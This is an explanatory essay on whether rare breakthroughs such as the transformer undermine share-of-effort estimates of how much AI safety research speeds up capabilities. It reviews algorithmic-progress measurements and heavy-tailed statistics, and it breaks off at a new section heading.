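# Do rare breakthroughs undermine estimates of how much AI safety research advances capabilities?

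## What capability externalities are and how they are estimated

AI safety research aims to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm. Researchers look for ways to detect when systems go wrong, make them withstand attack and behave as their designers intend, and limit misuse. Much of this work consists of experiments on the same kinds of model that AI companies sell, and some of the results also make those models better at ordinary tasks. For example, a training method that stops a chatbot from inventing facts also makes it a better product. Many safety researchers think AI is already advancing too fast, so they see this side effect as a drawback, though they disagree about how large it is.

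Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, use "capabilities externality" to mean the unintended contribution of a piece of safety research to making AI systems more capable. Capabilities here include accuracy on typical tasks, reasoning on typical problems and decision-making in typical environments. In economics, an externality is a cost or benefit that falls on outsiders, such as the smoke from a factory.

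Hendrycks and Mazeika explain capability externalities with a plot of a safety score against general capability. A researcher starts from model A and wants a higher safety score. The researcher could raise the safety score alone, which gives model B, or raise safety and capability together, which gives model C. Someone who looks at just the safety score may see no difference between B and C, but only the step from A to C has a capability externality.

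Hendrycks and Mazeika give truthfulness as one example. A researcher can make a model more truthful by improving its accuracy (it gets more answers right), its calibration (its stated confidence matches how often it is right) or its honesty (it asserts only what it holds to be true). Improving accuracy also improves general capability, so they advise safety researchers to concentrate on calibration and honesty.

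They do not treat extra capability as bad in itself. A more capable model may avoid more failures or do more damage. Some ordinary capability work also helps safety. For example, pretraining, the long first phase of training on large amounts of data, makes models more accurate and often more robust. So the size of a capability externality does not show whether it does harm.

Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend estimating capability externalities by testing each new safety method on a standard capability benchmark, such as accuracy on the image-recognition dataset ImageNet. Their example is anomaly detection, the task of identifying inputs unlike those a model was trained on. Ordinary models with higher ImageNet accuracy tend to be better at this task, but some methods improve anomaly detection with hardly any change in accuracy.

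A benchmark test of this kind measures gains that come from the method itself, but misses the other ways safety research can speed up AI. Somebody may read a safety paper, see a weakness in current models and design a better model two years later. Or a tool for inspecting models may shorten the time that engineers elsewhere need for each experiment. To include these effects, which aren't visible at publication, people have resorted to marginal estimates of how much one more paper, project or researcher adds to capabilities.

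### Some background from machine learning

A neural network is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers, often billions of them. To train one, engineers feed it examples, compute how far its output is from the right answer, adjust the numbers slightly to reduce the error, and repeat. A language model is trained on passages of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. Training compute is the total arithmetic used in training. More compute generally produces a better model because it allows a larger network or more text. Better methods can also improve a model by making more effective use of the same compute. Safety research mostly contributes to methods, though a method that makes AI products sell can also raise spending on compute.

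Until about 2017, the standard network for language was the LSTM (long short-term memory). An LSTM processes text one word at a time and keeps a running summary of fixed size. At each word, learned switches called gates set how much of the old summary to keep and how much of the new word to add. This makes training slow, because modern chips get their speed from doing thousands of calculations at once, but the network cannot process the 500th word until it has finished the 499 before it. Information from the start of a long passage can also be lost as the summary is updated.

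In 2017, researchers at Google introduced the transformer, which, unlike an LSTM, keeps no running summary of the text. Instead it uses an operation called attention, in which the network computes weights for each word over other words in the passage and takes in information from them in proportion. In the sentence "The keys that I left on the table are gone", it can connect "are" to "keys" directly, without passing through the words between. During training it can process all the words of a passage in parallel, which makes fuller use of the chips and lets engineers train much larger models on much more text. The drawback is that when the model writes, each new word requires a pass over all the earlier ones, so the computation per word grows with the length of the text, while an LSTM's stays constant. Most large language models are transformers, and the design is the usual example of a breakthrough,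 meaning a single idea that accounts for a large part of later capability gains.

In a heavy-tailed distribution, a few very large values make up much of the total. Human height is not heavy-tailed, since the tallest of a hundred adults contributes little more than 1% of their combined height. But if 99 people own $100,000 each and one more owns a billion dollars, the billionaire owns about 99% of the group's wealth. An estimate scaled up from five randomly chosen members would most likely miss the billionaire and put the total at about a hundredth of its true value.

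### The share-of-effort estimate

The best-known marginal estimate comes from *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (Christiano, 2023), a defence of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare or rate a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict their judgements, and engineers train the first model to produce outputs that the second one scores highly. Paul Christiano worked on the technique at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 for safety reasons. He saw it as a basic step needed before researchers could test more ambitious ways of supervising AI. By the time he published the defence in January 2023, some people in the safety community were arguing that the work had done more harm than good, because it made AI systems more useful and profitable and so hastened dangerous capabilities.

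Part of Christiano's reply was specific to RLHF. For instance, he thought that training a model to imitate good examples worked nearly as well. But he also gave a general reason to expect the capability externalities of safety research to be a small part of total progress. His argument is a share-of-effort estimate, which divides up total progress according to the share of people or papers involved. It has three steps.

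One way to estimate how much safety research advances capabilities is to start from headcount. Safety researchers are a small fraction of the people who work on AI, so if everyone contributed equally to capabilities, safety researchers would account for the same small fraction of progress.

Safety researchers contribute less to capabilities than capabilities researchers do, because they are not trying to advance them. Improving models is hard even for people who work on nothing else and choose their projects for that purpose. People who choose projects for other reasons should, on average, produce less capability progress per year of work, so safety research's share of that progress should be smaller than its share of researchers.

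The last step accounts for crowding. Christiano describes AI as a field with diminishing returns to simultaneous human effort, because people working on the same problems duplicate one another's work and compete for the same opportunities. Adding or removing one researcher therefore changes progress by less than the average researcher's contribution.

Christiano put no numbers on these steps, but an example with invented numbers shows how the steps combine. Suppose safety researchers are 2% of the field and each contributes a tenth as much to capabilities as a colleague who is trying to advance them. Their share of the effective effort is then 0.02 × 0.1, or 0.2%. Suppose also that progress grows with the square root of effort, a simple way to represent diminishing returns. Without the safety researchers, progress would be about 0.1% slower, or about nine hours over a year. If they published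 a thousand papers that year, each paper brought progress forward by about half a minute on average.

Nobody would hesitate over a single paper given a result like that. However, the calculation doesn't account for what the papers contain, and Christiano offered the reasoning as a starting expectation that the details of a particular case could overturn. He complained that critics of RLHF mostly had not engaged with those details realistically.

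Christiano did give figures for his own work. He guessed that his involvement in RLHF and early language-model training at OpenAI between 2017 and 2020 put him among the 100 people who did most to accelerate AI progress, but not among the top 10. He also guessed that he had sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent during those years, perhaps bringing powerful AI closer by a few days (0.3% of four years is a little over four days). He called these wild guesses and thought one could argue for higher or lower figures. He added that this was in some sense a big acceleration and that it would be wrong to dismiss it as unimportant.

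These personal figures are far larger than an equal share of the field's progress would be, which implies that contributions are quite unequal. If the person ranked about 100th accounts for 0.3% of progress, and everyone ranked higher accounts for at least as much, then about a hundred people account for at least 30%, assuming their effects can be added. Christiano added the figures long after he wrote the post, partly in response to comments by Oliver Habryka, who credited RLHF with most of ChatGPT's success and therefore with a large effect on investment in AI.

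### The objection from breakthroughs

The worry about rare breakthroughs concerns the method of estimation, not just one person's figures. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to work out the computations inside a trained neural network, discussed it in 2023 while debating which of their findings to publish, but it applies to any branch of safety research.

Most findings lead to no major advance in either safety or capabilities. A few have enormous effects, as the transformer paper did. If the effects of research are heavy-tailed, a few publishing decisions will account for most of the impact. A researcher who has published five minor papers and seen no harm from them therefore has little evidence that publishing a major one would be safe.

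If one safety paper in a thousand were a breakthrough for capabilities, five papers in a row would have a 99.5% chance of being harmless. If the rate were one in a hundred, the chance would still be 95%. A researcher with five harmless papers can therefore hardly tell the two situations apart, although the second is ten times as dangerous.

It is also hard to learn from papers that did have some influence on capabilities, because few capability advances last. Researchers constantly propose changes to the design of neural networks, but most of the gains fade in larger models or never reach the leading systems. Among the exceptions are attention, residual connections, which carry a layer's input around it unchanged, and layer normalisation, which keeps the numbers inside the network within a steady range. If a safety paper inspires a new network design that has no lasting effect, that is weak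 evidence that safety research is harmless, because most new designs don't last and a single one that did could matter a great deal.

Past papers may also look harmless because the research was too immature to have large effects of any kind. If today's tools for understanding neural networks reveal little, they will do little to make models either safer or stronger. Better tools might do both, in which case the past record would be a poor guide once the research began to succeed.

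Taken this far, the objection applies to every step of the share-of-effort estimate. Headcount matters less if one small group can have the idea that changes the field. Researchers' aims also matter less. The transformer's inventors presented it mainly as a better system for machine translation, and it became the basis of models that write software. Diminishing returns are most plausible where many people pursue the same improvement, but a breakthrough may be an idea that hardly anyone else is pursuing. Habryka made a related point about ChatGPT in his exchange with Christiano, writing that such effects tend to be heavy-tailed, so anyone who singles out the biggest one has a decent chance of underestimating it.

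The safety benefits of research are heavy-tailed too. An unusually good safety paper might do more for safety than hundreds of ordinary ones, and it might also be the paper that advances capabilities most. This makes it hard in practice to weigh safety benefits against capability advances, but a record of minor papers is still an unreliable basis for an estimate.

The objection contains three claims, and a person can accept one without the others.

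The historical claim is that a few ideas account for most of the progress in AI. Researchers can try to measure this, for example by asking how much more compute an LSTM would need to match a transformer. The rival view is that progress comes mainly from growing compute and many small improvements, in which case there are few opportunities for anyone to cause a very large advance by accident.

Another claim is that breakthroughs cannot be recognised in advance. Concentration alone would not make publishing a gamble, since researchers who could spot the few dangerous papers beforehand could hold those back and publish the rest without worry. Recognising two years later which paper mattered does not help, because a published idea cannot be withdrawn.

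The remaining claim, that averages therefore mislead, depends on which average is meant. The mean effect of the safety papers published so far leaves out any breakthrough that has yet to happen. Christiano instead starts from the whole field's total progress, which already includes the transformer. A heavy tail could therefore make one of these calculations unreliable without undermining the other. Someone deciding whether to publish may also want to know the chance of a very large effect, which no average gives.

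## How much language-model progress came from a few ideas

To test whether a few ideas account for most AI progress, researchers need a common unit for comparing very different inventions. They usually use the compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times more training compute it would take to match the benefit of a new method without using it. If an old design needs 300 units of compute to reach a given score and a new design needs 100, the new design's compute-equivalent gain is 3×.

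Efficiency gains multiply, so the credit each method gets for saving compute depends on which came first. Suppose a company adopts a 10× method and a 2× method, and a job that took 100 units of compute now takes 5. If the 10× method came first, it saved 90 units and the 2× method saved 5. In the opposite order, the 2× method saved 50 units and the 10× method saved 45. Logarithms remove the dependence on order because they turn multiplication into addition. In base 10, log 10 is 1 and log 2 is about 0.3, so the 10× method accounts for 1/1.3 of the total gain, or about 77%.

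A breakthrough's share of progress looks smaller on this scale than it would if we counted the compute saved. Thirteen improvements of 1.2× each multiply to a little over 10×, so together they count about as much as a single tenfold breakthrough.

### Two measurements of the transformer

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, worked from published results. They gathered about 230 language models from 2012 to 2023 for which they knew the size, the amount of training text and the score on standard test passages. They then fitted a formula for the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next word:

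L = A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network), D is the amount of training text, and the other letters on the right are constants fitted to the data. The loss falls as N or D grows. To account for better methods, Ho and colleagues let each parameter and each word of text count for more each year. They estimate that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months. In the conference version of the paper, their 90% interval is wide, at 2 to 22 months. Extending the central trend from 2014 to 2023 gives a total gain of about 22,000×.

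To isolate the transformer's effect, Ho and colleagues added a factor that lowers the loss for transformers only. They estimated that a transformer's loss is 4.6% lower than that of another design with the same number of parameters and amount of training data. Because loss falls slowly as compute grows, the other designs would have needed 7.2 times the compute to close the gap (95% interval 3.3 to 45.7). Ho and colleagues divided log 7 by log 20,000 to estimate that the transformer accounts for about 20% of all algorithmic gains, or nearly two years of progress at the average rate. The same calculation with the ends of the interval gives 12% and 39%.

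Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) instead ran experiments on a small modern transformer in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They replaced one component at a time with an older one and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same loss. The paper was first posted in November 2025, and the figures here come from a later revision unless stated otherwise. Most components mattered little. Going back to an older activation function (a simple operation inside each layer) multiplied the compute needed by 1.17, and going back to an older way of encoding word order multiplied it by 1.44. Placing the normalisation step after attention rather than before it multiplied it by 1.87. The choice among common schedules for shrinking the adjustments during training made less than 5% difference.

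They also trained LSTMs and transformers at a range of sizes and found that the transformer's lead widened as compute grew. They extended both trends to 1.3 × 10²² arithmetic operations, which they took as a typical training budget for a notable model in 2023, and estimated that replacing the LSTM with an early transformer gave a gain of 352× at that budget.

A better balance between model size and training text gave another 3.7× gain. In 2020, OpenAI researchers advised developers to put most of any extra compute into a larger model. In 2022, DeepMind researchers found that model size and the amount of training text should grow in equal proportion.

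The remaining changes together came to 2.6×. Most of that came from mixture-of-experts, a design in which only a few parts of the network are active for each word. Gundlach and colleagues did not test this design but took a figure of 2× from other papers.

| Change | Gain | Logarithm (base 10) | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early transformer | 352× | 2.55 | 72% |
| Better balance of model size and text | 3.7× | 0.57 | 16% |
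| Everything else they counted | 2.6× | 0.41 | 12% |
| Total | 3,360× | 3.53 | 100% |

The total is short of 22,000× by a factor of about 6.5. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that the gap could come from better data, errors in their extrapolation or a long tail of innovations they didn't examine. If those other innovations explained the whole gap, the transformer's share would fall from 72% to 59%, still about three times the share that Ho and colleagues found.

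### Why the two figures differ

Compute alone does not explain the disagreement. Ho and colleagues also estimated 6.6×, with an interval of 3.2 to 28.2, at 10²² operations, which is close to the budget Gundlach and colleagues used. The experimental figure of 352× is more than fifty times larger and far outside that interval.

Much of the gap probably comes from how the statistical formula handles the transformer. In the formula, the transformer's advantage hardly changes with compute, rising from 6.6× at 10²² operations to 7.2× at 10²⁵. All other improvement is counted as part of a smooth yearly trend. If the real advantage grows with compute, and companies use more compute every year, then part of the transformer's benefit will look like steady yearly progress.

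Steven Byrnes gives an illustration in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026). Suppose the transformer is N times as efficient as the LSTM at 2018 scale and 10N times as efficient at 2025 scale. Suppose also that everyone switches to transformers in 2018 and spends the next seven years making them bigger, inventing nothing else. An analyst who measures progress against the LSTM will still find an extra tenfold gain after 2018.

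Ho and colleagues knew that designs can scale differently, and tried versions of the formula in which the effect of size and data changes over time. These predicted the observations about as well as the version they chose. They also noted that their figure could understate the transformer's importance if the design made it easier to use large amounts of compute. Their result therefore isn't strong evidence against a larger gain at 2023 scale.

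The transformer's measured advantage also depends on what it is compared with. Gundlach and colleagues compared it with one kind of LSTM, while Ho and colleagues compared it with every other design in their data, including some newer than the LSTM. The choice of baseline even affects the apparent speed of progress. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that a series of ever-larger mixture-of-experts transformers improves by about 63% a year when compared with LSTMs. Compared with ordinary transformers, the same series has a constant 2× advantage and so doesn't improve.

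Gundlach and colleagues overstate how closely their estimate of the transformer's gain matches that of Ho and colleagues. They put the gain at about 77× for 2017 levels of compute, and write that Ho and colleagues attribute 60× to the same transition. Ho and colleagues' 2024 estimate is 7.2×. The mistake probably comes from a figure of 61× that Ho and colleagues quote as an example from Hernandez and Brown's *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020).

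That figure comes from translation between English and French. Seq2Seq, an LSTM system from 2014, took 4.0 × 10¹⁹ operations to train. A transformer from 2017 reached the same quality about 20% of the way through a run of 3.3 × 10¹⁸ operations, or after about 6.6 × 10¹⁷, which is 61 times fewer. Hernandez and Brown made the same comparison with a system that Google had introduced a year before the transformer, and got only 9×. The two comparisons use different levels of quality, but some of the 61× probably reflects improvements that engineers made between 2014 and 2016.

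Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, used the transformer paper's own translation results to estimate an efficiency gain of 20× to 50×. The upper figure comes from comparing the transformer with an ensemble, a group of networks whose outputs are combined, which is an inefficient way to reach a given quality. Estimates for the transformer around the time of its invention run from 9× to 77×, depending mostly on which model it is compared with.

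### Weak points in both estimates

The models that Gundlach and colleagues trained all had fewer than 30 million parameters, while leading language models in 2023 had many billions. Their largest LSTM runs used around 10¹⁷ operations, so the 2023 figure depends on extrapolating to about a hundred thousand times more compute. The original version of their paper extended the trends to 10²³ operations and found a total gain of over 20,000×. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho, the first author of the 2024 study, called that extrapolation heroic and pointed out that the way gains depend on scale might itself change at larger scales.

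Gundlach and colleagues tested how much their estimated total gain of 3,360× depends on the slopes of the two trends. They changed the difference between the slopes by 25% in either direction while keeping the lines fixed to the measured results at 10¹⁶ operations. The total gain ranged from 485× to 35,860×. Under a cruder test that also shifts the lines within the measured range, it ranged from 17× to 2.16 million×. The transformer and the better balance of size and text still made up most of the total in every case, so the finding that gains are concentrated is more robust than the total itself. But these tests only vary the slopes, so they would not detect an important innovation missing from the list or an LSTM that was weaker than it needed to be.

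The comparison may underrate the LSTM. Using a single layer was reasonable at this size, since a two-layer version did worse at every size tested. But engineers have spent years learning how to train large transformers, while Gundlach and colleagues found very little published work on scaling up LSTMs, so nobody knows what the best LSTM would look like with a 2023 budget. They accept that a thorough search for better settings might narrow the gap. On the other hand, they trained on passages of only 128 tokens (words or pieces of words), which may have hidden part of the transformer's advantage, because attention is most useful in long passages.

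The gains also don't multiply as neatly as the definition suggests. At the smallest scale, Gundlach and colleagues multiplied the separately measured gains, including the move from the LSTM, and got 21.7×. When they compared the complete modern transformer with the LSTM directly, the gain was 7.9×. For changes made after 2017, the product of the separate gains was 3.55×, but the measured combined gain was 1.33×. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The engine may perform worse there than in a Model T because the other parts don't suit it, so this test would overrate the modern engine.

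They therefore scaled down the small improvements in their breakdown, which made the transformer's share larger. Without that adjustment, its share would be about 64%. The figure for mixture-of-experts may also be too low. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites one study that found a gain of 7× at 10²² operations and another that found 20× at 10²⁰. With everything else unchanged, the transformer's share would fall to about 63% if the right number is 7× and 56% if it is 20×, which is still more than half the total.

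The 22,000× total has problems too. Ho and colleagues got it by extending a trend, and never observed a gain that large between any two models in their data. Their formula also assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given time. If developers with more compute also have better methods, the effects of compute and methods are hard to separate. The economist Parker Whitfill argued that this could badly bias the estimate, and Anson Ho conceded that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower.

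### The case for many small steps

Growth in training compute may have contributed more to progress than any idea did. Ho and colleagues estimate that training compute grew about a millionfold between 2014 and 2023, compared with their estimate of a 22,000× gain from better methods. On a logarithmic scale, compute accounts for 58% of the combined growth and the transformer for 8%. If the transformer's gain was instead 352× and the total for methods was 3,360×, the transformer's share rises to about 27%. These shares treat compute and methods as separate causes, but companies could spend so much on training partly because transformers made good use of the chips.

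Among methods, better data is the transformer's strongest rival as a source of progress. For *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) took a published training recipe and a public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained small models on combinations of them, and tested the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. With 10¹⁹ operations, replacing the 2019 text with the 2025 text gave a 12.0× gain, and replacing the 2019 recipe with the 2025 recipe gave a 3.7× gain. On a logarithmic scale, data accounts for about two thirds of the combined gain.

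The 2019 collection consisted of about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. Later collections drew on scrapes of the whole web. Their makers removed poor pages with increasingly sophisticated filters, including programs trained to predict which pages would make a model better. This work involves a lot of trial and error by many teams, and no single paper on it stands out as the transformer paper does.

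However, the 2019 recipe was GPT-2, which is already a transformer, so the comparison begins after the breakthrough. It shows that progress within the transformer era came from many changes to data and design, but it doesn't measure how those changes compare with the move away from the LSTM. Patel and Han also warn that good filtering may matter less for large models, which have the capacity to learn from poor text as well. They think model research helped mainly by making larger training runs possible, for example by keeping the numbers in the network from growing out of control. An experiment at a fixed, small budget can't measure this. When they changed both text and recipe, the gain was about 15× over six years, well below the 44× predicted by multiplying the two separate gains.

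Byrnes reaches a similar conclusion about the period since 2018, though he wrote quickly and has no experience of training language models. He guesses that changes to the learning method itself have added less than 10× on top of the transformer. He checked this against nanochat, a small model by the researcher Andrej Karpathy that matches GPT-2 for about one six-hundredth of the original cost. Byrnes suggested that hardware might account for 6×, data for 8×, the learning method for 5×, and tuning the software to the chips for 2.5×. He chose these numbers to multiply to 600, so the example shows only that a large drop in cost doesn't require another breakthrough.

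Developers also describe their own progress as a mix of small and large improvements. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who wrote that every leading AI company regularly finds efficiency improvements, many worth about 1.2×, some about 2× and, occasionally, one about 10×. The small improvements can outweigh the large ones if they are common enough. Matching the 352× estimated for the transformer would take about 32 improvements of 1.2×, assuming they multiplied perfectly.

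A recent example is Kimi K3 (2026), a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI with a new attention design. In its announcement, Moonshot reports that K3 turns compute into capability about 2.5 times as efficiently as its predecessor, Kimi K2. The company credits two architectural changes, a sparser mixture-of-experts, and refinements to training and data. If these five changes contributed equally, each would have multiplied efficiency by about 1.2. The announcement doesn't give their separate contributions, so one change may account for most of the gain.

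The economist Robin Hanson made a more general argument in *How Deviant Recent AI Progress Lumpiness* (2018), during a long-running debate with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky thought one AI project might leap far ahead of the rest, and cited AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go without human games, in support. Hanson replied that one large success is weak evidence about the overall pattern, just as one big earthquake should not much change estimates of how earthquakes vary in size. He argued that research on innovation finds that most of the value usually comes from many small advances.

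Hanson proposed a test based on citations. In most fields, the distribution of citations per paper follows nearly the same curve once citations are divided by the field's average. If AI progress depended unusually heavily on a few breakthroughs, its citations should be unusually concentrated in a few papers. Hanson expected they wouldn't be, but he did not check. He also recognised that citations might reflect a paper's rank within its field instead of the size of its contribution, in which case every field would show the same curve no matter how much its progress depended on a few breakthroughs.

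Even if Hanson is right that AI is no lumpier than other fields, a few AI papers could still have very large effects. Citations in most fields fit a lognormal curve, with most papers getting few citations and a small number getting a great many. Hanson was arguing against the belief that AI is exceptional, but the objection to share-of-effort estimates only requires that some papers matter far more than others.

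### A possible later breakthrough

Most of these estimates cover pretraining but not what developers do to a model afterwards. The biggest recent advance in this later stage is the reasoning model, which writes out a long series of intermediate steps before it answers. OpenAI released the first, o1, in September 2024. Its developers used reinforcement learning to reward useful chains of reasoning, which required little extra training compute.

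Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (Ho and Berg, 2025) estimates the gain from reasoning models as an equivalent increase in training compute. Ho and Berg fitted an S-shaped curve to the benchmark scores of OpenAI's ordinary GPT models against their training compute. They used the curve to estimate how much compute an ordinary model would have needed to match o1, then divided that by the compute used for GPT-4o, o1's likely starting point. The gain was about 9× on a set of difficult science questions. Across several science and mathematics tests and two companies' models, the central estimate was around 10×, with individual results between 1× and 100×.

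Ho and Berg thought this was plausibly more than the transformer had contributed, at least on those tests. That holds if the transformer's gain was 7.2×, but not if it was 352×. The comparison is also uneven, because the transformer estimates are based on how well models predict text, while the reasoning estimate is based on exam scores. Some of the benefit of reasoning comes from extra computation each time the model answers, and compute-equivalent gain doesn't count that computation. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote 10 to 20 times as much text with extended reasoning on as with it off, and Ho and Berg attribute roughly half of that model's gain to the longer answers. Around a tenth of the benchmarks they examined showed essentially no improvement. Models barely improved, for example, at guessing where a photograph was taken.

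Reasoning models are also hard to trace to a single paper. Researchers had been prompting language models to work through problems step by step since 2022, and reinforcement learning is decades older. OpenAI's contribution was to make the two work together on a large model. So even a tenfold gain did not necessarily begin with one publication that somebody could have held back.

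## What rare large effects do to an average

Even on the lower estimate, the transformer accounts for about a fifth of the gains from better methods, though it came from just one of the many thousands of AI papers published in those years. A sample of a few dozen papers will probably not include a paper with an effect that large, so the sample's average effect will be too low.

An estimate of the average effect can be far off if it misses a rare breakthrough. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that one safety paper in 1,000 brings powerful AI forward by 300 days, and each of the others brings it forward by 0.1 days, a little over two hours. The mean effect is 0.001 × 300 + 0.999 × 0.1, or about 0.4 days per paper. The breakthrough accounts for three quarters of that mean.

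Suppose a reviewer picks 50 of these papers at random and measures the effect of each one perfectly. There is a 95% chance (0.999⁵⁰) that the sample contains no breakthrough, in which case its average is 0.1 day, a quarter of the true figure. If the sample does contain a breakthrough, the average is about 6 days, which is 15 times too high. No sample of 50 can have an average close to 0.4 day. The reviewer would need about 3,000 papers for a 95% chance of including at least one breakthrough, and about 56,000 to bring the typical error in the mean down to 10%.

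A more careful reviewer would calculate which breakthrough rates the 50 harmless papers rule out. If the rate is p, the chance of 50 harmless papers in a row is (1 − p)⁵⁰, which falls to 5% when p is 5.8%. At 95% confidence, the sample therefore rules out only rates above 5.8%. At a rate of 5.8%, the mean effect would be about 17.5 days per paper, or 175 times the sample average.

The 17.5 days is the top of a range, and the reviewer's best guess also changes little after the harmless papers. Suppose the reviewer initially thinks that rates of one in 1,000 and one in 100 are equally likely, so the expected effect is about 1.75 days per paper. Fifty harmless papers raise the probability of the lower rate from 50% to 61%, and the expected effect falls only to about 1.45 days.

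### Effects of every size

Real effects don't come in just two sizes. A common model for quantities that range from tiny to huge is the Pareto distribution, named after an economist who studied incomes. If the smallest possible value is 1, the chance that a paper's effect exceeds x is

P(X > x) = 1/x^α

The exponent α sets how quickly large values become rare, so a lower exponent means a heavier tail. With an exponent of 1.2, the mean is 6 but the median is only 1.8. About 12% of papers are above the mean, and the top 1% hold 46% of the total. Higher exponents give much less extreme results:

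| Exponent | Median | Mean | Papers above the mean | Share held by the top 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1.8 | 6 | 12% | 46% |
| 1.5 | 1.6 | 3 | 19% | 22% |
| 3 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 30% | 5% |

A reviewer who sampled 50 papers from the first of these distributions would typically get an average of a little under 4, when the true mean is 6. This error is smaller than in the two-size example, but it shrinks very slowly as papers are added. Nassim Taleb's *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) tabulates how many observations are needed to make a sample mean as reliable as the mean of 30 observations from a normal distribution (the bell curve). For one-sided distributions with an exponent of 1.5, the number is 737. At 1.25 it is about 1.9 million, and at 1.125 about 186 trillion. The first distribution's exponent of 1.2 lies between the last two, so a reliable average would take millions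 of safety papers at least, more than will ever be written.

In *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables*, Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo (2020) suggest, as a rule of thumb, treating any variable with a tail exponent of 2.5 or less as impossible to forecast in practice, because its sample mean is too unstable. They were writing about pandemic deaths, but the arithmetic is the same for any quantity with such a tail.

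A record with no huge values can't show that the tail is thin, either, because a long run of small values fits both thin-tailed and fat-tailed distributions. A single huge value, however, is enough to reject a thin-tailed one. Taleb's example is the Argentine stock market, which fell so far on one day in August 2019 that anyone who had estimated the tail from earlier prices had to revise the estimate immediately. Revising it toward a thinner tail would take a very long calm period.

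### When there is no mean

Some distributions have no finite mean, so the average of a sample doesn't settle as the sample grows. Dividing the possible effects into tenfold ranges shows why. With an exponent of 1.2, papers with effects between 1 and 10 contribute 2.2 to the mean, those between 10 and 100 contribute 1.4, and those between 100 and 1,000 contribute 0.9. The contributions keep shrinking, and they add up to 6. With an exponent of exactly 1, each of the infinitely many ranges contributes 2.3, so the sum has no limit. With an exponent below 1, each range contributes more than the one before.

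Some data on innovation have exponents below 1. In *Uncertainty and the size distribution of rewards from innovation*, Scherer, Harhoff and Kukies (2000) collected the profits, royalties or market values of patents, start-up companies and new drugs. The top tenth of each sample held between 48% and 93% of the total value. When they fitted a Pareto distribution to the most valuable cases, the exponent was below 1 in every sample except the two of new drugs, where it was 1.22 and 1.36. But a lognormal distribution, which always has a mean, usually fitted the full data better, so the far tail may be thinner than these exponents imply.

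Financial value is only a rough measure of effects on AI capabilities, but citations may be a worse one. In *The size distribution of innovations revisited*, Silverberg and Verspagen (2004) estimated exponents of around 0.7 for the financial returns to patents and between 3 and 5 for the number of times later patents cited them. In a pure Pareto distribution with an exponent of 3, the top 1% would hold about 5% of the total, a tenth of what they would hold with an exponent of 1.2. If AI papers behave like patents, Robin Hanson's proposed test of checking citation counts for lumpy progress would make progress look much more even than it is.

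A paper's effect on AI timelines has an upper limit, so its mean is always finite. If powerful AI would otherwise arrive in 20 years (7,300 days), no paper can bring it forward by more than that. Up to that limit, each tenfold range of effect sizes can still contribute more to the mean than the range below it. War deaths also have a limit, the world's population. *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (2015) uses that limit to correct an apparently infinite mean, and gets a finite mean at least 1.5 times the average of the recorded wars.

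A limit of this kind makes the mean finite, but the mean is still hard to estimate. For example, papers' effects might follow a Pareto distribution with an exponent of 0.7 and a minimum of 0.1 day, with anything above 20 years counted as 20 years. Half of all papers would then have an effect of less than 0.3 days, but the mean would be 9.4 days. Nearly a third of that mean would come from the one paper in about 2,500 that reaches the limit. If the limit were 10 years, the mean would be 7.6 days. The mean therefore depends partly on a guess about when powerful AI would otherwise arrive, and almost any sample of 50 papers would miss the papers that raise it most.

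### The reply from total progress

Christiano's share-of-effort estimate avoids the sampling problem because it starts from the whole field's progress, including breakthroughs. Researchers can measure that total from the models, even if no one knows which papers caused it.

If safety papers are 2% of all AI papers, and every paper's effect is drawn from the same distribution, then each paper has the same expected share of total progress. The shares add up to 100%, so the expected share of all the safety papers together is 2%, however heavy the tail. This holds even for a Pareto distribution with an infinite mean, because a share can't exceed 100%.

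A heavy tail does change how far the actual share is likely to be from 2%. Suppose ten equally important breakthroughs account for all of a decade's progress, and each has a 2% chance of coming from a safety paper. There is an 82% chance that none of them did, which makes safety research's contribution zero. There is a 17% chance that exactly one did, which makes it 10%, and a small chance of two or more. The average is still 2%. So safety research would probably have produced none of the breakthroughs even if its papers were just as likely as any others to be breakthroughs.

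Total progress also limits how common large breakthroughs can be. Suppose the field publishes 50,000 papers a year, 1,000 of them safety papers, and that their effects add up. Together, the papers can account for at most one year of progress per year. If each breakthrough brings powerful AI forward by 300 days, there can be at most about 1.2 breakthroughs a year, or one per 41,000 papers. The reviewer with 50 harmless papers could not exclude a rate of 5.8%, but at that rate the 1,000 safety papers would bring powerful AI forward by 48 years for every year of publishing. Even a rate of one in 1,000 is too high for a field of this size, because the safety papers alone would bring powerful AI forward by 400 days a year.

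If safety papers instead account for 2% of one year's progress, together they bring AI forward by 7.3 days a year, or about ten minutes per paper. These figures don't include any discount for researchers' aims or for crowding.

The field's total progress is also uncertain, because a decade contains few breakthroughs. If transformer-sized advances arrive at random, once a decade on average, about 37% of decades will have none and 26% will have at least two. Someone who measures progress only from 2019 will leave out the arrival of the transformer, and anyone who projects the past total forward is assuming that the next decade will bring about as many breakthroughs. This uncertainty affects the estimate in days much more than the estimate of safety research's share. To convert the share into days, a forecaster has to predict how fast the whole field will move, which is hard but not specific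 to safety research.

### Do safety papers have the same tail?

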